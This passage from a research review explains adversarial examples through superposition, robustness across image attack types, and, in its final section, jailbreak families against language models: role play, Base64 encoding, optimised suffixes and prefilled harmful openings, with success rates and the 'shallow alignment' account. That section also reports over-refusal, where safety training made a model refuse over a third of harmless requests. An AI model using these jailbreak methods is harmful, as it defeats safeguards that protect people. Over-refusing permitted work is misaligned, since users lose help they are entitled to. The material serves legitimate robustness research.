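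Projected gradient descent (PGD) found changes very close to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random changes. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a network without nonlinear units the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores and would be equally correct if the class vectors were perpendicular. With ReLUs added to the output, the similarity was still 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks.

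Two attacks that do not use the network's gradient also moved towards the predicted direction. In a separate run with 90 classes, one that estimates slopes from small differences in the scores reached a similarity of 0.79 to that direction, and one based on random search reached 0.55, compared with 0.97 for PGD. All three attacks search the same set of perturbations, so these results don't test the account on a held-out family of attacks.

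Removing superposition is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class vectors became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. The number of classes is also unlikely to explain the adversarial examples. Under attacks of length 0.2, a network with eight classes in two dimensions was right 11.1% of the time, but one with ten classes in five dimensions was right 87.2% of the time. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not alter that class's inputs.

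Stevinson and colleagues used the same networks to test transfer, controlling the arrangement of the arrows through the data. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the angles between them. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks that started from different random weights ended up with different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for pairs of classes tended to appear together, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

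All these networks learned to use the same evidence for the same labels, so sharing features is not enough for an attack to transfer. The networks also need to store those features in similar arrangements. Similar arrangements could give networks a shared bug, which Crawford and colleagues' measure would count as a feature.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck layer of two, three, five or ten dimensions just before the class scores. For each attack that successfully changed the predicted class from s to t, they measured how far the change to the pixels pushed each class's score and how much each class vector overlapped with w_t − w_s, the difference between the vectors for t and s. They compared these two measurements across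 the other eight classes, leaving out s and t because the attack affects both by design.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy without attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, limit 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest networks, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation fell as the bottleneck widened, and the same happened in two other network designs and on three other sets of photographs.

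Part of this fall comes from how the two lists are built. A class's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation, so for a small change the first list depends only on the direction in which the activation moves. In two dimensions there are few ways to move from one class to another, so any successful attack is likely to go roughly along w_t − w_s. In ten dimensions the class vectors barely overlap, so the predicted side effects are near zero and there is little to correlate. The result shows that side effects follow the arrangement of the class vectors, but not that this arrangement made the attack succeed.

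The last row of the table tests the account more directly, and the result counts against it. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the crowding among the class vectors, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The attack defeated about 80% of the correctly labelled pictures when the bottleneck had two dimensions and about 85% when it had ten. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50% to 77% while accuracy under attack stayed low, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity. That seems right, but the figures also imply that crowding among the class vectors did not keep these networks vulnerable. The cause could still have been superposition in earlier layers, or something else.

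A bottleneck can form without anyone designing one. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in transformers with no added bottleneck. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin found the opposite in linear classifiers, where weaker regularisation produced the tilted, fragile boundaries. The findings may not conflict, because the correlation describes the form of a successful attack, not how easily attacks succeed.

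### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis used a different toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. It has no classes, so they measured an attack by how much it worsened the reconstruction. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so the network packs in more of them. They measured this packing as features per dimension, which would reach 5 if all 100 features had arrows of length 1.

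Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. The dip fits the theory because a feature's false signal on its opposite is negative, and the ReLU at the output sets negative values to zero, so the attacker has little to exploit.

Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs, which could itself affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this effect should work against the trend they found, because inputs with fewer features switch on fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through. When they held the data fixed and used adversarial training instead, both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension fell. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

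But the robust networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three arrows in two dimensions. The first two are at right angles, and an attack moves the prediction from class 1 to class 2. If the third arrow lies halfway between them, the attack doesn't change the third input. If it instead lies halfway between the first and the opposite of the second, the attack changes the third input more than it changes either of the other two.

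### Superposition in ResNet18

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, then rebuilds the activation from that description. With more superposition, there are more features to learn and they are harder to tell apart, so the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a small image classifier, that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of features allowed per description, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust versions.

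The error is only a proxy for superposition because anything that makes activations easier to describe can lower it. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could have lowered it, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine textures. Its activations might then vary in fewer ways, and almost any compression method would rebuild them better. Repeating the comparison with a method that does not assume superposition would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also tests causation in only one direction. Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and measured the error, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network.

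They also counted how many features the autoencoder used to describe each activation, averaged over 100,000 images. If attacks work through interference, attacked images should activate more features.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| First stage | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second stage | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third stage | 73 | 75 | 101 |
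| Last stage | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but the one-step attack (the fast gradient sign method) barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength. But one-step attacks often fool ordinary networks, as in the panda example, so unless this one rarely worked, a network can fail without a large rise in active features in the last stage.

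The rise under PGD may also have a simpler explanation. Autoencoders trained on ordinary images may need many features to approximate any unfamiliar activation, and PGD probably produces more unfamiliar activations than a single step does. Counting features after moving activations as far as PGD does, but in random directions, would show how much of the rise comes from unfamiliarity alone.

### Which features does adversarial training drop?

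Adversarial training might reduce superposition by making a network drop some features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in the toy network of Gorton and Lewis by choosing in advance which features would be fragile. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and called them robust, multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust, then trained networks at four levels of sparsity. At every level, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features, shrinking their arrows almost to nothing, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

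The chosen feature sizes largely determined which features the network would drop. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a faint one, and the network's loss is the squared error, so dropping a strong feature increases it 900 times as much. The attack was also large enough to erase every faint feature in a typical input. It could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 when each feature is present 12% of the time, and those faint features have a combined length of only about 0.5. Interference makes faint features even less worth keeping, because a strong feature near its full size of 6, with an overlap of only 0.1, adds about 0.6 to the reading of a faint feature that never exceeds 0.2.

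Adversarial training did cause the network to drop features, since ordinary training sometimes kept all 100 at the same feature sizes. But one group was 30 times fainter than the other, so it is not surprising that the network dropped exactly that group. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to this ratio, and running the experiment at ratios of 2 or 3 would show how much the exact match depends on it.

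The faint features also only approximate the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, as Elimadi acknowledges, because the toy network has no labels to predict. An earlier experiment in the same paper used 100 features of equal size, none designed to be fragile. Adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training did, and those it dropped tended to interfere more with the rest. So adversarial training seems to limit how many features the network represents, and to drop the faint ones when some are much fainter than others.

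Elimadi's explanation could weaken Gorton and Lewis's argument. If adversarial training first removes fragile features, and superposition falls only because fewer features remain, the fall may be a by-product of robustness and not its cause. The case for superposition as a cause would then rest mainly on the experiments that changed superposition directly, in toy networks and the vision transformers.

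### A primary cause or one of several?

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Besides their experiments, they argue that it could explain why attacks look like noise (they change many unrelated features at once), why adversarial training reduces accuracy (it gives up some of the extra capacity that superposition provides), and why robust networks are easier to interpret (their features overlap less). They concede that they cannot measure how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

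Stevinson and colleagues make a narrower claim, that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their toy networks support sufficiency well, since adding superposition produced adversarial examples and removing it eliminated them. Earlier experiments support the claim that superposition isn't necessary. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of black and white half-images had only two classes and 10,000 inputs, so it didn't need to pack class vectors together, but fitting a few noise images was enough to make it fragile.

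The narrower claim fits the evidence better. To call superposition the primary cause, researchers would need to show that most successful attacks on ordinary networks fail without it. The closest available experiment widened the bottleneck in the vision transformers, and accuracy under attack stayed almost the same. That result doesn't rule out a large role for superposition elsewhere in the network. Stevinson and colleagues observe that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so removing one weakness can leave another that is nearly as easy to exploit.

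### Clean neurons and crowded layers

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks have. Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this classic evidence. Cammarata now attributes such neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, to faults in its design. After standard improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

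Other work from November 2026 suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, though they add that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

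These findings count against one kind of evidence for superposition, but they do not measure interference. Chan's *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) explains that neurons can have several meanings without superposition, for example when features lie at right angles but not along individual neurons. The reverse is also possible. In the five-class example, each input represents only one class, but the inputs interfere because all five write into the same two dimensions.

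Language models have a similar structure. Their neurons read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through the whole network and has far fewer entries than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even if researchers found a perfect set of features, the network would still have to write and read them through a space with few dimensions, so the connections between them would interfere.

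The amount of interference also depends on how many neurons are active together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the 2.9% limit of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This doesn't show that larger models have more interference, because their residual streams are also wider.

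A more basic objection is to the assumption that features are directions whose effects add up. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Neither result should occur under the interference formula, because doubling a change should double its effects and adding two changes should add their effects. The formula may still hold for the small changes in many image attacks, but these results give reason to trust it less for large changes to a language model's activations.

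Cammarata's work on image classifiers bears more directly on adversarial examples. Cammarata trained the improved InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. If a network with limited capacity merges related concepts instead of representing more features, the pressure toward superposition may be weaker in practice than in the toy models. Attacking these networks at each size, and measuring the overlap between the directions their neurons write to, would show whether vulnerability rises with interference even when neurons each represent one concept.

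## Why does robustness to one image attack fail to cover others?

The experiments on superposition, like most earlier ones, used norm-bounded attacks. If one mechanism made every image attack possible, removing it would also protect a network against rotations and even artificial fog. Nobody yet knows how to remove such a mechanism directly from a large network, so researchers check indirectly by training a network against some attacks and then testing it against others.

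### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attackers. One could change every value in a photograph by up to 4/255, an L∞ limit. The other could change the values by a total of 2000/255, an L1 limit, which is enough to take almost eight values from black to full brightness. They trained another network on whichever of the two attacks gave the higher loss for each photograph. The last column below shows union accuracy, the share of photographs that a network still gets right when the attacker can choose either attack for each one.

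| Training | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against L1 attacks gave most of the available protection against L∞ attacks, but training against L∞ attacks gave little protection against L1. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, one network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, the lower of the two specialist networks' scores. The jointly trained network scored about five points lower than that.

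The shortfall was larger on handwritten digits. Networks trained separately for each attack type kept 91.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best jointly trained network had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Part of this gap comes from the training method. The joint networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops an L∞ attacker, who can't push a blank pixel over it. An L1 attacker can push a few pixels over it, but can't use the gradient to choose them because it is zero below the threshold. The gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in training therefore missed errors that attacks without gradients later found.

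### Rotations, fog and snow

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks on a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift. Under the worst combination, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 2.8% of photographs correctly, and one trained against L∞ attacks classified 6.0% correctly. On digits, L∞ training cut accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. The drop came mainly from shifts, since L∞ training cut accuracy from 89.8% to 34.1% under shifts alone but hardly changed it under rotations alone. Training instead on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 70%.

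The two kinds of attack also differ in how an attacker finds them. A grid search over rotations and shifts cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.8%, but a gradient search cut it only to 62.7%, because the loss has many small peaks where the gradient search gets stuck. The steep, nearly linear slopes that help explain norm-bounded attacks therefore don't explain these failures well.

Even a network trained on both families of attack can fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split its allowance between the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one family for each image, and fell to 56.0% when it could mix them.

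Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, held out six attacks from training: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to a picture's JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. In each case the attacker optimised the distortion, for instance by choosing where the fog was thickest. They scored a network against each attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths, dividing by the total of the best accuracies that training on that attack achieved, and multiplying by 100. These are the scores for networks trained against L∞ attacks on 100 classes of ImageNet:

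| Largest change in training, in brightness levels | None | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against L∞ attacks | 7.3 | 46.4 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average score on the six held-out attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Mild L∞ training tripled the score on held-out attacks, so these attacks have something in common with L∞ attacks. Stronger training then raised the L∞ score but lowered the held-out score. Lower accuracy in general explains only some of that drop. As the training limit rose from 8 to 32, the held-out score fell by a quarter, while accuracy on unattacked photographs fell by only about a tenth.

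Training against L2 attacks did better, with a held-out score of 50.7. Adding L∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. By comparison, networks trained directly on one of the held-out attacks scored above 80 against it.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

More recent methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) starts with an L∞-robust network and trains it further on L1 and L∞ attacks, penalizing differences between its outputs on the two attacked versions of an image. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the network's weights less correlated. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialist networks and chooses among them for each input. All three papers report union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

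| Method | Photographs | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Singh | CIFAR-10 | 53.3% |
| Jiang and Singh | ImageNet | 29.1% |
| *S2O*, smaller limits | CIFAR-10 | 59.9% |
| *S2O*, larger limits | CIFAR-10 | 37.5% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | CIFAR-100 | 18.2% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | ImageNet-100 | 39.7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the networks and limits differ. Between the two *S2O* rows, the score falls by 22 points as the L∞ limit rises from 2/255 to 8/255 and the L2 limit from 0.5 to 1.5. The gains in 2026 were small. With the same limits and the same small network, *S2O* improved on Jiang and Singh's method by less than a point, and *Robust CurveMoE* beat the older methods in its comparison by a little over two points.

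Attacks outside the three norms remain harder to resist. Jiang and Singh tested a network on six attacks it had not trained on, and its accuracy against each was between 40% and 61%. When the attacker could choose among the six for each photograph, accuracy fell to 26.1%. A network trained only against L∞ did worse, at 19.1%.

Testing against a single norm misses much of this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Their accuracy against the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than against L∞ alone, and L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. A broader benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), covers nine attack types, including colour shifts, at 20 strengths each.

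### Two attackers that no classifier can resist

Better training may not be enough, because for some pairs of attackers, no model can resist both. Suppose each example has 101 inputs. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, and each of the other 100 equals 0.2 times the label. One attacker may change every input by up to 0.4. The other may change any of the inputs, by up to 1.6 in total.

A classifier can easily resist either attacker alone. It can resist the first attacker by using only the first input, which stays at 0.6 or more in a positive case. It can resist the second by adding up the other 100 inputs. They total 20 in a positive case, and the attacker cannot lower that total below 18.4.

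Now let the first attacker lower every input of a positive case by 0.4, and let the second add 1.6 to the first input of a negative case:

$$(1,\ 0.2, \dots, 0.2) \;\rightarrow\; (0.6,\ -0.2, \dots, -0.2) \;\leftarrow\; (-1,\ -0.2, \dots, -0.2)$$

Both attackers arrive at the same point, so the second fools the classifier if it answers "positive" and the first does if it answers "negative". The same happens with all the signs reversed. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier's accuracies against the two attackers therefore add up to at most 100%, a total it could reach by always answering "positive".

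The example simplifies a task with noisy inputs, for which Tramèr and Boneh proved the same limit. They also proved a similar limit for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. If the inputs form a grid, a small shift can hide the informative input among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring every position the informative input might move to, but it must then rely on the weak inputs, which an L∞ attacker can reverse.

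Photographs may not contain such conflicts. The proof applies only if two permitted attacks turn pictures of different classes into nearly the same picture. That shouldn't happen when the changes are small enough that people still recognise both pictures. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They suggest only that networks may rely on superficial patterns with similar properties.

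### When the true label changes

The shared point in the example can have only one true label, so one of the attackers must have changed the true label of its input. A classifier that "resists" this attacker by keeping its old answer is wrong. An invariance attack is designed to cause this mistake by changing the true label while the model's answer stays the same.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argued that networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and too insensitive to some that do. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gave an extreme case. A classifier that always answers "3" perfectly resists ordinary attacks on pictures of a 3, but it also answers "3" after someone has redrawn the digit as a 5.

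Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program took a digit, found the most similar example of a different digit, and moved the first towards the second within an L∞ limit. They also edited some digits by hand, then asked 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, the program's edits changed people's answers on 37% of digits, and the hand edits did so on 88%.

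The researchers then tried a network that was mathematically proven to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another, where keeping the old label was a mistake. Undefended networks did better on invariance attacks. On the 21 digits that the program had successfully altered within a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on a third, while a network trained against L∞ attacks of that size agreed on none.

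Reducing sensitivity can make invariance attacks more effective because a norm treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they change the label. Suppose a change of 0.3 is enough to turn a particular 3 into a 5. Training with a limit of 0.4 teaches the network to answer "3" for that 5. A limit below 0.3 avoids this but leaves the network exposed to larger changes that don't affect the label. In practice, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on invariance attacks.

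Standard test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test digits contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 in this dataset and barely changes under an L∞ perturbation of 0.4, but it doesn't define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network. This evidence comes from digits, where networks can withstand large changes. For photographs, they offer only examples, such as a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain.

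### One cause or several?

Whether a feature is robust, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, depends on the set of perturbations allowed. In the two-attacker example, the first input is robust against one attacker and fragile against the other, while the opposite is true of the remaining hundred. Both attacks succeed because the classifier relied on a feature that the attacker could reverse. But a defender who acts on this explanation will discard the hundred inputs in one case and the first input in the other, and no input is robust against both attackers. An explanation can therefore hold for every family of attacks without providing a common defence. Jacobsen and colleagues go further and argue that "adversarial example" is a single name for several failures, which may have different causes.

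A defender of a unifying account can reply that one cause may make networks vulnerable to each family of attacks in a different way. A network that relies on superficial patterns will use some that pixel noise can reverse and others that rotation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises only the patterns its own attacks reverse, so the network may replace them with others that are just as superficial. If so, the failures to generalise are evidence about adversarial training but provide little evidence about the cause.

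The same photographs tend to resist different attacks, which supports the reply. For the CIFAR-10 network trained against both L∞ and L1, if the two weaknesses were unrelated among the photographs it classified correctly, about 45% of photographs would have survived both attacks, but 61.1% did. Tramèr and Boneh's simpler explanation is that some photographs are easy to classify whatever the attack. Comparing many networks on the same photographs would avoid this problem, and Kang and colleagues' results allow a version of that comparison. As L∞ training got stronger, scores against L∞ and held-out attacks first rose together and then diverged, which suggests that the attack families share only part of their cause.

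*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks and reports that training against norm-bounded attacks improves robustness to most of the others, which it calls semantic, while training on most semantic attacks reduces robustness to norm-bounded ones. If both kinds of attack shared a single cause that either kind of training removed, training on each kind should improve robustness to the other. But the network had already been trained against L∞ attacks, so the later training may have erased some of what it had learned. Further training on unattacked photographs would show how much robustness is lost this way.

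A better way to test whether different families of attack share a cause would be to change the proposed cause without training on any attacks. If the cause is shared, vulnerability to every family should fall, then return when the cause is restored. If the causes are separate, only one family should respond. The closest result so far comes from AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of altered, non-adversarial pictures. In tests by Kang and colleagues, it improved a standard network's scores against seven of eight attacks (for example, from 15.8 to 28.6 against fog and from 2.7 to 6.1 against L∞) and left the score against JPEG attacks at 1.8. This is some evidence for a shared cause, but it doesn't identify the cause, because AugMix can change almost anything in a network.

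## Why does safety training leave room for jailbreaks?

Training a language model against one kind of jailbreak can leave it open to others, much as training an image classifier against L∞ attacks leaves it open to fog. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found that a role-play attack worked on 75% of harmful requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and it even refused a harmless request framed the same way. Yet at least one of their other attacks on Claude succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests in the test. The first broad explanations of jailbreaks attribute them to how developers train these models.

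### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. After this stage, known as pretraining, they train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. If x is a harmful request and the sample answer is a refusal with tokens r_1, r_2 and so on, the loss is

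$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into allowed and forbidden, and whether it refuses can depend on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model answered the one that read like a textbook exercise and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the answer's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, so a seriously unsafe answer gets zero reward even if the request sounds innocent.

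### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two objectives. In role play, for example, a refusal would break the instructions and be an unlikely continuation of the text.

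The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand an encoded or translated request without having learned to refuse it.

Control experiments gave some support to both ideas. An attack that asked GPT-4 to open its answer in an agreeable way worked on 22% of the requests (seven), while a version that asked for a neutral greeting worked on 6% (two). With such small counts, the difference is suggestive at best. A comparison between models is better evidence for mismatched generalisation. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave a harmful answer to 3%. GPT-4 could read Base64 and gave a harmful answer to 34%.

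Wei and colleagues therefore argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from the training itself and each new ability opens up inputs that safety training may have missed. Results for a more recent ability, piecing together scattered information, fit this prediction. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful aim a model has to infer from separate fragments. One model still gave unsafe answers 18% of the time after one kind of safety training designed for reasoning models, and 45% of the time after another. Both kinds also made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 1.6%.

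### Do two causes rule anything out?

Most attack families fit either cause with a little effort:

| Family | As competing objectives | As mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | The persona's instructions conflict with refusal | Safety training included few such personas |
| Optimised suffix | The suffix makes an agreeable opening more likely | Safety training included no meaningless strings |
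| Encoded or translated request | A plain refusal is an odd continuation of the exchange | Safety training did not cover the code or language |
| Many-example prompt | The examples set a pattern to continue | Safety training included few prompts of this length |

Researchers have classified the same attacks differently. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts attacks that search for a prompt under competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds lack of robustness as a third cause, along with a category for mixed attacks. Wei and colleagues built their strongest attacks by combining methods based on competing objectives with methods based on mismatched generalisation, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the success of combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalisation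 alone. It is hard to think of a successful jailbreak that would count as evidence against the two-cause explanation.

Each cause on its own does make predictions, however. If a family of attacks works because safety training missed some kinds of input, training on similar inputs should make those attacks less effective. This holds for translation attacks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in 44 languages also protected a model in 16 others, where attacks succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often than in the trained languages.

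If a family of attacks exploits a conflict between objectives, training on more examples may not remove the conflict. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts with harmful text that breaks off partway. Refusing them goes against the model's pretrained habit of continuing text coherently. Training on three types of these prompts made the model more vulnerable to most of the other types. The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but running both kinds of training on one model would help tell the causes apart.

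### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more specific fault, called shallow safety alignment. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of only its first token or two, while leaving the model as likely as before to produce the rest once those tokens are in place.

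To find out where training had changed the model, they compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a 90% probability and the pretrained model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

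A second measurement shows how much the opening of an answer matters. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal.

Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model had to learn to refuse even after it had begun to answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities.

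| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training contained no optimised suffixes, so they are a held-out family of attacks. On the simplest reading, shallow training accounts for about half of their successes on the first set of requests and 71% on the second. The link is plausible because the search for a suffix usually aims only to make an agreeable opening to the reply more likely. But the new training also gave the model more practice at refusing, and that alone might have helped.

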